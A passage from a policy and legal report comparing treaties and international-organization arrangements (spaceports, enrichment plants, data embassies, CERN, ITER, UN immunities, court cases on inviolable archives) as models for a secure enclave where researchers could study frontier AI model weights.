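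The promise has been tested only lightly. UK Parliament records show that scrutiny of the treaty ended on 1 December 2020, which cleared the government to ratify it. In January 2023 the American company Virgin Orbit launched a rocket from Cornwall. The rocket failed over the Atlantic, so Britain never had to decide who could examine American wreckage on British soil. The United States has also agreed to host on similar terms. Its agreement with the European Union provides for "Secure Zones" at an American launch base, where the Union can keep protected equipment for its Galileo navigation satellites.

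The badge clause looks the most useful for an enclave. The treaty counts contractors and employees of American licence holders as "U.S. Participants" even if they are citizens of another country, so the United States could in principle authorise a Kenyan or a Korean researcher to enter a segregated area in Britain while keeping most British officials out. But the treaty is otherwise designed to stop people from learning how the rocket works, which is the opposite of an enclave's purpose. The model weights might also stay on the site for months, while a rocket is gone after the launch.

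### Centrifuges that operators may not open

Uranium enrichment plants house foreign technology for decades. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that grew out of the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These tall cylinders spin fast enough to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones, and they can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them.

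When Urenco's technology was later exported lawfully, its three governments wanted treaties first. They signed one with the United States in Washington in 1992 and one with France in Cardiff in 2005. The centrifuges now run at Urenco's plant in New Mexico and at the French operator Orano's plant at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley. They come from the Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco and Orano own jointly.

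The manufacturer's staff build and install the centrifuges, and the operators run them as "black boxes". The operators feed in uranium gas, collect the enriched product and watch the instruments, but don't receive the design or open the casing. Even Orano, which owns half of the manufacturer, has to keep its plant staff away from the technology. This is practical because a centrifuge can spin for years without repair, and because operators need to know only its inputs and outputs.

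The two host governments gave up the chance to learn from the machines on their own soil and promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. They kept their ordinary jurisdiction. In New Mexico, for instance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the plant.

The peaceful-use promise has been tested. The United States needs enriched uranium for the reactors that make tritium, a gas used in its warheads. The Department of Energy has long treated the output of the New Mexico plant as off limits for this purpose, although the plant is on American territory and the alternatives are expensive. A powerful host can evidently keep an inconvenient promise. The promise not to copy the machines has been a weaker test, because the United States and France already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment methods, and so had little reason to steal another method.

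For an AI enclave, the treaties offer a model for handling the host's technicians, who could keep the power and cooling running without reading the weights. They don't help much with the researchers, who need to examine the weights. Stolen weights would also be usable much sooner than stolen centrifuge drawings, which Pakistan needed years to turn into working machines. A thief could run the weights as soon as they had enough chips.

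### Data embassies

Estonia's government does much of its work online and worries about losing its servers in an attack. In June 2017 it signed an agreement to keep copies of its essential data in Luxembourg, an arrangement known as a data embassy. OECD OPSI, the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory, describes the data centre there as government-owned. *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), from Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés, contains the text and an official commentary.

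Luxembourg gave up much more than Britain did. Under Article 3, the premises are inviolable, and no Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval. Estonia is presumed to approve entry in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action. Article 5 protects Estonia's equipment from every form of legal process. Article 6 treats the stored data as Estonia's archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize, and lets Estonia use encryption and diplomatic couriers. Luxembourg must also protect the rooms to the same standard as its own, which the commentary links to NATO's standards for physical security.

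Under Article 8, international and EU law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's own laws supplement them where applicable. According to the commentary, the data centre isn't legally an embassy and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations doesn't apply to it. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction", but the text doesn't support this.

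The people who work there also get no privileges or immunities, so the Luxembourg police could arrest someone who left the building with a stolen drive. A developer would like that, but it would need to look more closely at Articles 5 and 6, which cover equipment that belongs to Estonia and data that Estonia stores. Weights that a private company placed there for its own use might not be covered, so an enclave treaty would need to name them.

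The agreement handles disputes better than the spaceport treaty does. Either state can take the other before three arbitrators, whose decision is final, and if one side stalls, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to fill the empty seats. Leaving requires 24 months' notice. After that, Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, perhaps because Estonia is occupied, it must protect the data and equipment like its own archives until a legal representative appears.

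No dispute over the site has become public, but Estonia and Luxembourg both belong to NATO and the EU, and Luxembourg has little use for Estonia's population register, while almost any government could use a frontier model. The data can also stay encrypted until Estonia needs them, whereas white-box researchers need unencrypted weights every working day.

Saudi Arabia has proposed a commercial version. Its finance minister announced in Davos in January 2025 that the kingdom was working on rules for data embassies, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. In April its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law. Under the draft, private data centres in the kingdom would host a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's law, according to a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining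 digital jurisdiction* (2025). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains that in a "Private Hub", one of the draft's three types of hub, the guest country would be the sole operator.

Under its draft law, Saudi Arabia would give up more than Luxembourg, because foreign law would apply to what the hub hosts. But the draft doesn't seem to have passed. It was still under review in June 2026, according to a blog post, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). The law is also missing from a July list of the kingdom's new AI and data rules in DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026).

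That list does include a draft Responsible AI Policy, which would require government bodies, companies and non-profits to register AI systems and submit to audits. The operators of an enclave in Riyadh would need to know whether such rules applied to it. They would also want a treaty to back any hub law, since a state can amend its own statutes without their consent.

The World Economic Forum proposed a framework for data embassies in 2026. States can draw on it in negotiations, but it is not binding. No host has made any concession based on the framework alone, so it cannot show whether hosts keep their promises.

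### The case for a state's protection

Developers might accept a government site because the thief they fear most may be a foreign intelligence service. A company can hire guards and check references, but a state can also search police and intelligence files before admitting someone, follow a suspect outside the building, ask allied services about them, and imprison them. On his visit to Los Alamos, Keating saw that the laboratory stores some nuclear data on magnetic tapes in a robotic library, away from any accessible network, because the data are so sensitive. Staff with that experience could probably protect a model too.

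The researchers may also gain some independence from the developer. If the host holds a copy of the weights, its own staff can load them, check that they haven't changed between visits, and keep the logs from the company. But the host could then read the logs, which might bother a researcher from a rival country more than the company reading them would.

Vetting takes time, as it did at Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury, and a researcher on a three-month visit might never get a clearance. An enclave could escort everybody permanently, as the spaceport treaty requires for British staff near American rockets, but someone would have to pay the escorts.

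### Physical risks abroad

Frontier computing needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and a host can fail to supply either. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that he had never expected to spend so much time thinking about power and water. Supercomputers there now last three to five years, so the host also has to keep replacing them. An enclave can be much smaller, since running a model takes far less hardware than training it, but even a few racks of advanced chips are expensive and attractive to thieves.

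War is the larger danger. The Gulf states offer money and energy for data centres, but DGA Group notes that a recent regional conflict has added to the strain on Saudi finances. A data centre can't be moved if it comes under attack. Losing the copy of the weights would be bearable, because the developer would still have the originals. It would be worse if the guards fled and nobody knew who had the drives. Strong encryption would help if the keys were kept outside the building, because the developer could delete them and make the stored weights useless. This wouldn't protect a model that was already running when soldiers arrived.

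An enclave treaty would therefore have to settle in advance who may enter after a fire or an attack, who collects the drives and who may destroy them. The existing agreements cover some of this. Luxembourg's firefighters can enter the Estonian rooms without waiting for a call from Tallinn. When a launch project at a British spaceport ends, any controlled American equipment must leave the country or be destroyed on the spot, in a way both governments approve.

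### The host's goodwill

Researchers from other countries have the most to lose on a host government's site. The host can refuse them visas, delay their clearances or classify their papers, and it may do so because of a trade dispute unrelated to AI. None of the treaties above would help them much. The spaceport and centrifuge treaties protect the technology's owners against the host, and the data embassy treaty protects Estonia. None of them gives researchers from a third country a right to enter.

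A host can also change what the site is used for. At first, scientists used o3 on Venado for many kinds of research. Keating reports that the move to the classified network, which the laboratory had planned from the start, cut off a number of their projects. Those scientists could expect a replacement, because Los Alamos was planning two new supercomputers, one for less classified work. A foreign researcher who lost her place in an enclave would have to ask her own government to complain to the host.

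## A facility with the status of an international organization

The treaties covering rockets, centrifuges and data embassies give researchers from third countries no right to enter, but an international organization can obtain that right for them. The Code of the District of Columbia's *United States responsibilities for employees of the United Nations* records that the United States, when it agreed to host the UN, accepted a duty to let in people whom the UN authorises to do official business at its New York headquarters. The host of an enclave could promise the same to visiting researchers, even if it disapproved of their governments.

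Hosts sometimes break such promises. In August 2025 the United States refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials shortly before the UN General Assembly, citing national security. But an organization can at least protest on behalf of a researcher whom the host turns away, and its other members may support the protest.

### How a building gets its status

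International organization status usually rests on a founding treaty, a host agreement and some domestic law. The founding treaty creates the organization and binds its members, but it tends to cover immunities only briefly. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that Euratom, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. Its founding agreement, printed with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), provides for such privileges "as are necessary for the exercise of its functions" and leaves the details to later texts.

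A founding treaty may also leave the organization unprotected in most of its member states. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954, but fifty years later it had international status only in its two host states, Switzerland and France, according to CERN Courier's *New protocol accords CERN wider international status* (2004). A new protocol then offered the same status in every member state that signed. If an enclave had a similar gap, customs officers in a country that didn't recognise the organization could search the luggage of staff carrying a drive, as they could anyone else's.

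The host agreement turns the general promise into rules for a particular site. It identifies the premises, sets out when officials may enter, and covers visas, taxes and disputes. The premises can be just part of a building. The UK Government's *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024) defines them as "buildings or parts of buildings" that Britain has agreed to. A host country could in principle give this status to one floor of a developer's offices, so the weights would hardly need to move. The developer would then need permission to enter that floor, though it would still be the landlord and control the cables running into it.

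Some organizations operate for a long time without a full host agreement. The European Space Agency has been in Paris since 1975, where it relied on an annex to its founding convention. France has only recently granted the agency's longstanding request for an agreement that updates and completes the annex, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

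Domestic law makes these promises binding on police officers and judges. British courts, for example, apply a treaty only once legislation has given effect to it. Domestic law can also protect an organization before its host agreement takes effect. Under a French ordinance in the *Journal officiel de la République française* (2022), the organization can have inviolable premises and immunity from lawsuits for a limited period. The government can extend that period by up to a year if the agreement has been concluded but isn't yet in force when the period ends.

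A few hosts also protect bodies that no treaty created. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, is a foundation under Swiss law, yet it has had privileges and immunities in Switzerland since 2009. A private foundation that ran an enclave in Geneva could ask for the same. If the UN itself ran the enclave, it could rely on the 1946 convention, which makes all UN premises inviolable.

### The host's law inside the building

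Section 7 of the 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States puts the headquarters district under the UN's control and authority but keeps American law in force there, so stealing a laptop in the General Assembly building breaks New York law. American courts can hear cases about what happens in the district, unless the agreement or the 1946 convention provides otherwise.

The main exception is in Section 8, which lets the UN make the regulations it needs for its work in the district. American law doesn't apply there to the extent that it conflicts with those regulations. If the United States thinks a regulation goes too far, the dispute can go to three arbitrators, and the regulation stands until they decide. The United States kept the right to apply reasonable fire regulations.

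The UN has made only a handful of regulations under this power, on matters such as social security for its staff and a cap on damages for accidents in the district. An enclave would have more use for it. The organization might want to search every visitor on the way out, record every keystroke and keep the recordings for ten years. Local privacy or employment law might forbid some of this, but a power like section 8 would let the organization do it anyway. The host would surely refuse to let such regulations override its criminal law. That would also benefit the developer, because the law against theft protects its weights.

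### CERN's two hosts

CERN started in Switzerland and later expanded across the border into France. Jean-Michel Favre of its legal service calls the location "unique" in *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*. Switzerland gave the laboratory its status in 1955 and France in 1965. The two states then settled their respective responsibilities in the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965).

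Swiss law applies on the Swiss part of CERN's site and French law on the French part, except where the two states' agreements with CERN provide otherwise. Each state's police normally stay on their own side. In an emergency, officers investigating an offence on one side may cross over, arrest a suspect and seize evidence, but they must hand both to the other state's officers. If a French citizen commits an offence on the Swiss part, France tries her under French law, and Switzerland does the same for its citizens on the French part. This rule doesn't cover citizens of other countries.

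CERN's contractors regularly send cleaners and technicians across the French-Swiss border, and for decades it was hard to say which country's employment rules applied to them. Since 2014 this has depended on where the firm is likely to do most of the work, and CERN has to tell bidders in advance which rules will apply.

An enclave straddling the border between two host states might be safer because neither could control the whole site. But each rack of servers would be on one side of the border, and the state on that side would have the better chance of seizing it.

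Article V of the convention would worry a developer more, because it lets each state take whatever measures it considers necessary for its security. This has mattered little at CERN, which publishes its results and does no work for military purposes. If the building held a frontier model, the host's intelligence service could argue that national security required access to the model. An enclave treaty would need a much narrower clause.

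Favre counts about 3,200 employees at CERN and some 13,000 associated scientists, engineers and technicians, who belong to a home institution and come to use the equipment. Most people in an enclave would probably be visitors too, so its host agreement would have to be particularly clear about what visitors may do and what protection they have.

### ITER and the French inspectors

ITER's buildings and archives are inviolable under its *Agreement on the privileges and immunities*, which all the partners except the United States signed. But Article 14 of the founding agreement requires ITER to follow French rules on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, the environment and "protection from acts of malevolence", which for a nuclear site mainly means sabotage and theft. Under Article 12, ITER's immunities do not reduce this duty.

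The host agreement, published as *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* in the *Journal officiel de la République française* (2008), lets French officials inspect ITER's nuclear safety between five and ten times a year, sometimes unannounced. ITER's director-general agrees the inspection programme with the French authorities, which counts as consent to each visit. If inspectors find a problem, they can return as often as necessary until ITER has fixed it. Other official visits need fresh consent, except in a fire or similar emergency.

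The French nuclear safety authority used these powers in January 2022, when it refused to let ITER start welding together the sections of its reactor vessel. The authority still had unanswered questions, including some about radiation shielding. ITER had to wait, even though its premises are inviolable and it has seven powerful backers. France later extended similar powers to labour inspectors through an additional protocol, which the Sénat published.

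The weak point of ITER's arrangement is that its governing council must agree unanimously, under Article 6, to waive the immunity of the organization or its staff. If French prosecutors wanted to charge a Russian employee over something he had done as part of his job, Russia could block the waiver. That may be tolerable at ITER, where the partners share most of what they learn. In an enclave, a government might use its veto to protect an employee it had sent to steal research.

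### European XFEL, a company without immunities

European XFEL operates a large X-ray laser in a tunnel that runs from Hamburg to the town of Schenefeld. Scientists have used the laser since 2017. Like the founders of CERN, its member states signed a convention, in 2009, but they made a limited liability company under German law responsible for the facility. Research organizations from the member countries hold the shares. The convention asks governments to make travel easier for staff and visiting scientists, within the limits of national law.

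The company has none of the immunities that CERN and ITER have. German police can search its offices with a warrant, its employees can sue it in German courts, and a judge can order it to produce documents. It has done international science for years on these terms, which suggests that researchers from many countries can work together without inviolable premises. But physicists sharing an X-ray laser aren't handling another company's most valuable secret, and Germany has little reason to spy on them.

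### Which design suits a site that fears theft

An enclave should copy European XFEL if the likely thief is a visitor with a hidden drive, because the guards can call the police, who can search the building that afternoon without a waiver from a council of governments. The same openness is dangerous if the likely thief is the host's own intelligence service, which may be able to get a warrant or other legal authority to enter, possibly without the developer ever finding out.

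ITER's legal arrangement deals with both dangers better than the other two. Host officials stay out by default, but the host's security law still applies and its inspectors can enter on agreed terms. At an AI enclave, inspectors could check the locks, guards and access records without seeing the model weights. ITER's treatment of visiting researchers is also sensible, because France exempts them from work and residence permits but the host agreement doesn't give them the immunity from prosecution that staff have for their official acts.

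An enclave would need an easier waiver than ITER's, perhaps a decision by the director alone whenever the host's prosecutors show evidence of theft. The host would also need adequate laws on protecting model weights. When ITER arrived, France had decades of rules on guarding nuclear sites and inspectors who knew how to enforce them. No state seems to have anything as developed for model weights, so a host that copied Article 14 today would still have to write the rules that the article is meant to preserve.

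### How status can be lost

In the United States, the President can decide an international organization's status without a vote in Congress. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets the President grant immunities by executive order to any international organization in which the United States takes part under a treaty or an act of Congress. The President can also limit those immunities, or revoke the organization's designation at any time, because of abuse "or for any other reason".

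Presidents have used executive orders to set and change the privileges of international organizations in the United States. Ronald Reagan gave the police organization Interpol a restricted status in 1983, without the usual protection of its property and archives from search. Barack Obama removed the restriction in 2009 with a one-page order. ITER's status in the United States also rests on an executive order, which George W. Bush signed in November 2007. If a later president revoked it, the United States would still owe ITER the privileges it promised in the founding agreement, but American courts and customs officers might no longer respect them.

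The UN's status is more secure because it has a treaty with the United States that Congress authorised by law. An organization planning an enclave on American soil should insist on a treaty authorised in the same way, since developers and researchers would rely on the enclave's status for years.

Recent American withdrawals have mostly affected membership and funding. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. That month, President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 other bodies, 31 of them linked to the UN. His memorandum addressed participation and funding, not immunities. WHO's headquarters in Geneva remained inviolable because Switzerland grants that status, but the organization had lost its largest funder and planned to cut nearly a quarter of its workforce.

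An American withdrawal could have worse consequences for a body with premises in the United States. The Immunities Act covers organizations in which the United States participates, so a withdrawal removes the reason for granting immunity even if the President never formally revokes it. An enclave in Geneva would keep its legal protection, but American developers might stop sending it models.

Hosts outside the United States can also end an organization's status, and ITER's founders guarded against this. Euratom, which is formally the host, may not withdraw from the ITER agreement. The other partners may withdraw once it has been in force for ten years, but they still owe their share of the construction cost. CERN has less formal protection, since either host can end its agreement with the laboratory. Neither has done so, probably because both gain a great deal from having CERN there.

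### Does the status protect AI research from politics?

People have proposed a "CERN for AI" for years. Some want an institution that builds its own models, and others want one that studies the safety of models built by companies. Chatham House, a London policy institute, examined the second idea in 2024 and argued that CERN's immunities and direct government funding insulate it from political pressure "in a way not possible for even national labs". ITER similarly says its immunities are meant to prevent "any means of pressure or control from a Member or Government".

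International status seems to make a facility more independent of its host government. A minister can give orders to a national institute or cut its budget, whereas the staff of ITER, the fusion project in France, may not take instructions from any government, and France pays only part of the costs. Researchers at an international facility would therefore have a better chance of publishing embarrassing findings about a model that the host's army was using.

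Immunities offer much less protection against pressure from outside the host country. The White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, and it could have made the same request about a treaty organization with inviolable premises. Chatham House itself notes that such a body would depend on companies for information unless the law required them to share it.

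An organization's members can also bring politics into its work. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Chatham House cites this as protection against the actions of individual states, and CERN's members clearly had strong reasons. But CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024, which affected several hundred scientists who weren't responsible for the invasion. ITER kept Russia as a partner, and its agreement has no procedure for expelling a partner. The founders of an enclave would have to choose between these models, and a developer might refuse to supply an enclave that couldn't expel a hostile member.

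Chatham House also reports a worry that safety researchers at an international site would be further from the leading companies and might notice less of what happens inside them. METR's visit to Anthropic supports this, since much of what METR's staff learned came from interviews and internal records. A researcher in Geneva could study a model's weights closely and still not know that the company was about to change how it trained its next model. She would need the company's invitation to visit San Francisco and ask.

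Copying models is the other main worry. Chatham House notes that designing good tests may require copying a model, which could harm the developer's business and spread the model before anyone has tested it properly. Every extra site that holds the weights gives thieves another target. The enclave could connect to the developer's servers instead, but then the developer could cut off access, and the organization's legal independence would matter much less.

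One compromise may be to give the facility older models. Chatham House suggests that copying matters less for interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model functions inside, because such research may not need the latest models. A developer might be more willing to hand over the weights of a model it had stopped selling. The researchers would have the copy permanently, and a theft would do less damage. However, the researchers would learn less about the newest models, which governments worry about most.

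### Legal forms in the blueprints

The most detailed plan so far is *Building CERN for AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a European institution that would build its own trustworthy models, at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. They commissioned a legal comparison of six existing bodies, including CERN, and concluded that an organization like CERN would take too long to set up.

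Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a body that the European Union can create under Article 187 of its main treaty. It can take public and private money, set flexible pay and admit countries from outside the Union. Their example is EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for Europe. It became operational ten months after it was proposed, but the European Commission ran it until September 2020. They also cite auditors who found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023 because it struggled to recruit specialists.

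An enclave set up as a Joint Undertaking would have an advantage that the CFG plan doesn't discuss. The Union's protocol on privileges and immunities covers these bodies, so their premises are inviolable throughout the Union without a new treaty. The same protocol lets the EU's Court of Justice authorise legal measures against the Union's property. If a stolen copy of the weights was on one of the organization's drives, prosecutors could ask the Court for it without needing seven governments to agree.

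The drawback of the facility Petropoulos and colleagues propose is that it would be a European body. Membership would start with the EU, its close neighbours and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would get access to the most sensitive models, and partial members would work on less sensitive projects. An enclave could also offer partial access, for example by letting Indian researchers study an older model while their government negotiated for access to newer ones. But a government with partial membership might reasonably doubt findings about a model that its own researchers weren't allowed to see.

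*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also proposes that countries other than the United States and China build frontier models together. It leaves the legal form to the founding members but proposes a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating states, so that enough talented people work in the same place. If those facilities were in different countries, each would need its own host agreement, and the rules on police entry might differ between sites.

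Under both plans, members would build a model together and own its secrets jointly, so they could agree in advance who may see the weights and what happens if someone leaks them. An enclave's hardest problem, which both plans avoid, is that it would hold the property of a company that isn't a member and has no vote on the council. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading AI companies rely on trade secrets more than patents, and a trade secret can lose its legal protection once it becomes public. A developer would therefore want a contract with the organization and a way to enforce it despite the organization's immunity. ITER's privileges agreement is a suitable model, since it allows arbitration clauses in contracts and lifts ITER's immunity for the enforcement of awards.

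*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), addresses the concerns of an enclave more directly. It compares a joint laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project" and considers how to prevent leaks of sensitive information. It takes its operating model from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous viruses.

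The comparison with laboratories that handle dangerous viruses works for daily routine. These laboratories control every entrance, train people for months before admitting them, and plan for accidents. The comparison works less well for copying, since a scientist who smuggles out a virus needs a living sample and a suitable laboratory to grow more of it. It is also a poor guide to legal status, because governments and universities run most of these laboratories under ordinary national law. One American and one Russian laboratory hold the last known stocks of smallpox virus, and WHO has inspected them for decades instead of moving the virus to its own premises.

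Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2022) proposed a multilateral research institute physically located at an established academic institution. This could allow a quicker start, since the researchers would have colleagues and a library from the first day. But the corridors would be open and thousands of students would be nearby, so the developer would probably ask for the secured room to be somewhere else.

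### How long it takes

Governments signed CERN's founding convention in July 1953, and the laboratory had its host agreement with Switzerland in June 1955. The convention between France and Switzerland on the enlarged site came into force in March 1968, two and a half years after it was signed. ITER's partners had been working on the reactor's design since the late 1980s. They chose the French site in June 2005 and signed the founding agreement in November 2006, but the host agreement came into force only in April 2008.

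These delays would hurt an AI enclave more than a physics laboratory, because any frontier model the parties had in mind at the start of a three-year negotiation would be obsolete by the end. Abecassis and colleagues accept that CERN, ITER and similar precedents would need significant changes to work quickly enough. The treaty would have to cover whichever models a developer supplied later, and developers may be reluctant to commit to handing over models they haven't built yet.

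Founders can get an organization working sooner by applying its agreement before it enters into force. On 17 November 2006, four days before the partners signed the ITER treaty in Paris, the European Commission gave ITER provisional legal capacity and immunities throughout the European Union. ITER could hire people and sign contracts while the partners' parliaments were still considering the treaty. It also had to obey French security and safety rules from that day.

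## What inviolability keeps out, and what it does not

ITER must follow French security rules, but it decides whether French officials may enter, except during agreed inspections and emergencies. Many organizations get that power from wording in the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946). Some 162 states had ratified the convention by 2021, and later treaties usually repeat the wording exactly, as Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias note in the Lieber Institute's *Hacking International Organizations* (2021). The convention has separate rules for buildings, property and papers, and a developer's model weights could fall under one of them but not another.

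### Premises, property and archives

Section 2 deals with the courts. It gives the UN and its property immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN expressly waives it. Even a waiver doesn't extend to enforcement, such as bailiffs carrying off a computer. The next two sections contain the rules on physical interference:

- Section 3 makes the UN's premises inviolable. This rule covers a place, whatever is inside it.
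- Section 3 also bars search, confiscation and "any other form of interference" with the UN's property and assets. This rule follows the property anywhere, no matter who has it.
- Section 4 makes the UN's archives inviolable, along with all documents "belonging to it or held by it", wherever they are. The UN doesn't have to own a document, so a letter that a government lends it should count.

Suppose a developer lends an international body a server with model weights on it. While the server is in the body's building, the police can't reach it because they can't enter. If it goes out for repair, the rule on premises no longer helps. The property rule may not help either, since the server belongs to the developer. That leaves the rule on documents, which protects the weights only if they count as a document and the body still "holds" them while a technician has the machine.

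The Dutch headquarters agreement with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), published by Overheid.nl (1997), counts laboratories and parts of buildings as premises "irrespective of ownership", even if the organization uses them only from time to time. It is less certain that rented data centres qualify. Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025), in *Inviolability in the digital era*, think that servers reserved for one organization could make their part of a data centre that organization's premises. They don't think this applies to a commercial cloud where the organization shares machines with other customers.

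### Fires and the duty to protect

The 1946 convention has no exception for fire. Read strictly, it requires firefighters to wait for permission to enter, so many newer agreements presume that permission has been given. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describe the ICRC's agreement with Luxembourg, in force since September 2023. The agreement presumes permission for the ICRC's data centre, as the agreement on Estonia's data embassy does for the embassy, but not for the ICRC's ordinary offices. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that a fire among servers can destroy many people's data, and ICRC staff may not be there to notice it.

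An enclave would probably be empty at night too, so it needs the same presumption. But a thief, or a host's intelligence service, could set off the alarm to get in. The machines could erase their encryption keys from memory when the alarm sounds, so anyone who came in would find only encrypted drives. The operators would then check the room before loading the model again. They might lose a day's work to a false alarm, which seems acceptable.

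Inviolability also obliges the host to protect the premises from other people. In 1980 the International Court of Justice found that Iran had broken this duty by failing to stop militants from occupying the American embassy in Tehran. Some agreements state the duty explicitly. A 1994 agreement, reproduced by vLex, requires Cameroon to use "due diligence" to keep a UN information centre in Yaoundé secure.

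A host's duties against hackers are less clear. Luxembourg promises the ICRC the same protection it promised Estonia for any data centre that Luxembourg provides, but makes no such promise for commercial ones. If it learns of a cyberattack on the ICRC's systems, it must warn the ICRC without undue delay, but the agreement doesn't mention a duty to stop the attack. Raab-Gray and Marelli see a difficulty because the host can often detect attacks better than the organization can, but an organization that relies too much on its host may lose its independence. An enclave would have the same problem, since a host that monitors the cables to catch thieves can also see when the researchers are working and how much data they move.

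### The Tin Council's papers

Two English cases show how courts treat documents that have already left a protected archive. The International Tin Council, a London-based organization of governments, tried to keep the price of tin stable. It ran out of money in 1985, and its creditors went to court. British law gave the council's archives the same inviolability as an embassy's. Some of the parties had obtained council documents, and the council tried to keep these out of evidence in *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in December 1987.

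The defendants' barrister argued that inviolability protects papers only against the host state's officials and courts. On that view, a private person who stole a document could still use it as evidence. Lord Bridge rejected this argument. He reasoned that the purpose of the rule was to keep the papers private, and that a court would be condoning the violation if it let the thief, or anyone who got the papers from the thief, use them.

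The ruling applied only if the person receiving the document knew that nobody had authorised the handover. The council therefore gained almost nothing from its victory, because the Lords found that its staff had supplied the disputed documents with its authority.

The rule could make it harder for a developer to prove theft. Suppose an employee of the body running an enclave sells the weights to a rival company, and the developer sues the rival in London. The rival's copy came from the body's archive, so the court might refuse to examine it without the body's consent. The developer could show the court its original, but would want to compare it with the rival's copy to prove the theft. In the loan contract, the body should therefore consent in advance to the use of any stolen copy as evidence.

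### The leaked cable

The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018) concerned an American embassy cable published through WikiLeaks. Britain had removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean in the early 1970s, and in 2010 it declared a marine reserve around the islands. Bancoult, the chair of the Chagos Refugees Group, argued that the reserve's real aim was to stop the islanders from returning. He relied on the cable, which purported to record what a British official had told American diplomats in London. The government objected that the cable was part of the embassy's inviolable archive.

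The judges agreed that a court normally can't use documents from such an archive, but they held that this cable was admissible, for two reasons. (Bancoult still lost, because most of them thought the cable would have made no difference.)

One reason was that the embassy had sent the cable to Washington and elsewhere, and nobody had shown that the leaked copy came from the embassy. Lord Sumption's test was whether the embassy's staff controlled access to the document, regardless of who had written it or what it contained. Electronic files and documents from third parties could qualify, but a copy in the State Department's files was the State Department's document.

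Under the same test, each copy of a model would have its own status. The developer's original in California was never the international body's document, so the body's inviolability doesn't protect it. If the body sends a copy to a laboratory in a member state, the protection may end on arrival. Lord Sumption accepted that the sender could keep control through the terms on which it sent a document, but he didn't decide which terms would be enough. Lady Hale thought confidentiality markings could count. The body would be wise to agree on written terms before any copy leaves the enclave.

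The other reason for admitting the cable was that it was already public. In Lord Sumption's view, a document loses its inviolability once it is freely available to anyone who wants to read it, but not if it has been disclosed to only a few people.

Weights posted on a public message board, as those of Meta's LLaMA were, would therefore lose their inviolability. The developer could use the posted copy in court, though by then anyone could have downloaded the model. Criminal law, copyright and the law of confidence might still apply separately. If the thief instead sold the weights quietly to one buyer, the copy would remain inviolable. The rule thus hinders the developer most when a lawsuit might still stop the weights from spreading.

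National security may also be an exception to inviolability. In the 1940s, Canadian courts convicted a man of passing secrets to the Soviet embassy, using papers that a defector had taken from it. The courts relied partly on a state's right of self-preservation. The UK Supreme Court called that case controversial and didn't need to decide whether it was right. A host government that believed someone was using an enclave's model against it might make the same argument.

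The lawyer F. A. Mann argued that inviolability "simply means freedom from official interferences", which would let courts use stolen papers freely. British judges rejected his view and found little support for it among other scholars, but a foreign court, such as one in Geneva or Paris, isn't bound by their decision and could still adopt Mann's view.

### Weights on the body's machines and weights on a line

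If the body stores a loaned model on its own machines, the weights are arguably documents "held by it", because Lord Sumption's test covers electronic files that come from somebody else. But Buchan and Tsagourias think an organization's archives must be identifiable as its official records, and a company's product may not fit that description.

Control is a more practical problem. The developer will probably want to keep the encryption keys, put the model in a hardware enclave that the body's staff can't open, and be able to erase it remotely. Each precaution makes it harder to argue that the staff control access to the file. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that control needn't be exclusive, and that it is enough if the organization can access, change and delete the data, or transfer them to someone else. As ICRC employees they have reason to want broad protection, but their reading makes sense,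 since an organization doesn't give up confidentiality just because a contractor can also open its files.

The property rule is a weaker basis, because the developer still owns what it lends. Some scholars would extend the rule to anything an organization controls, while others tie it to rights that the organization can own.

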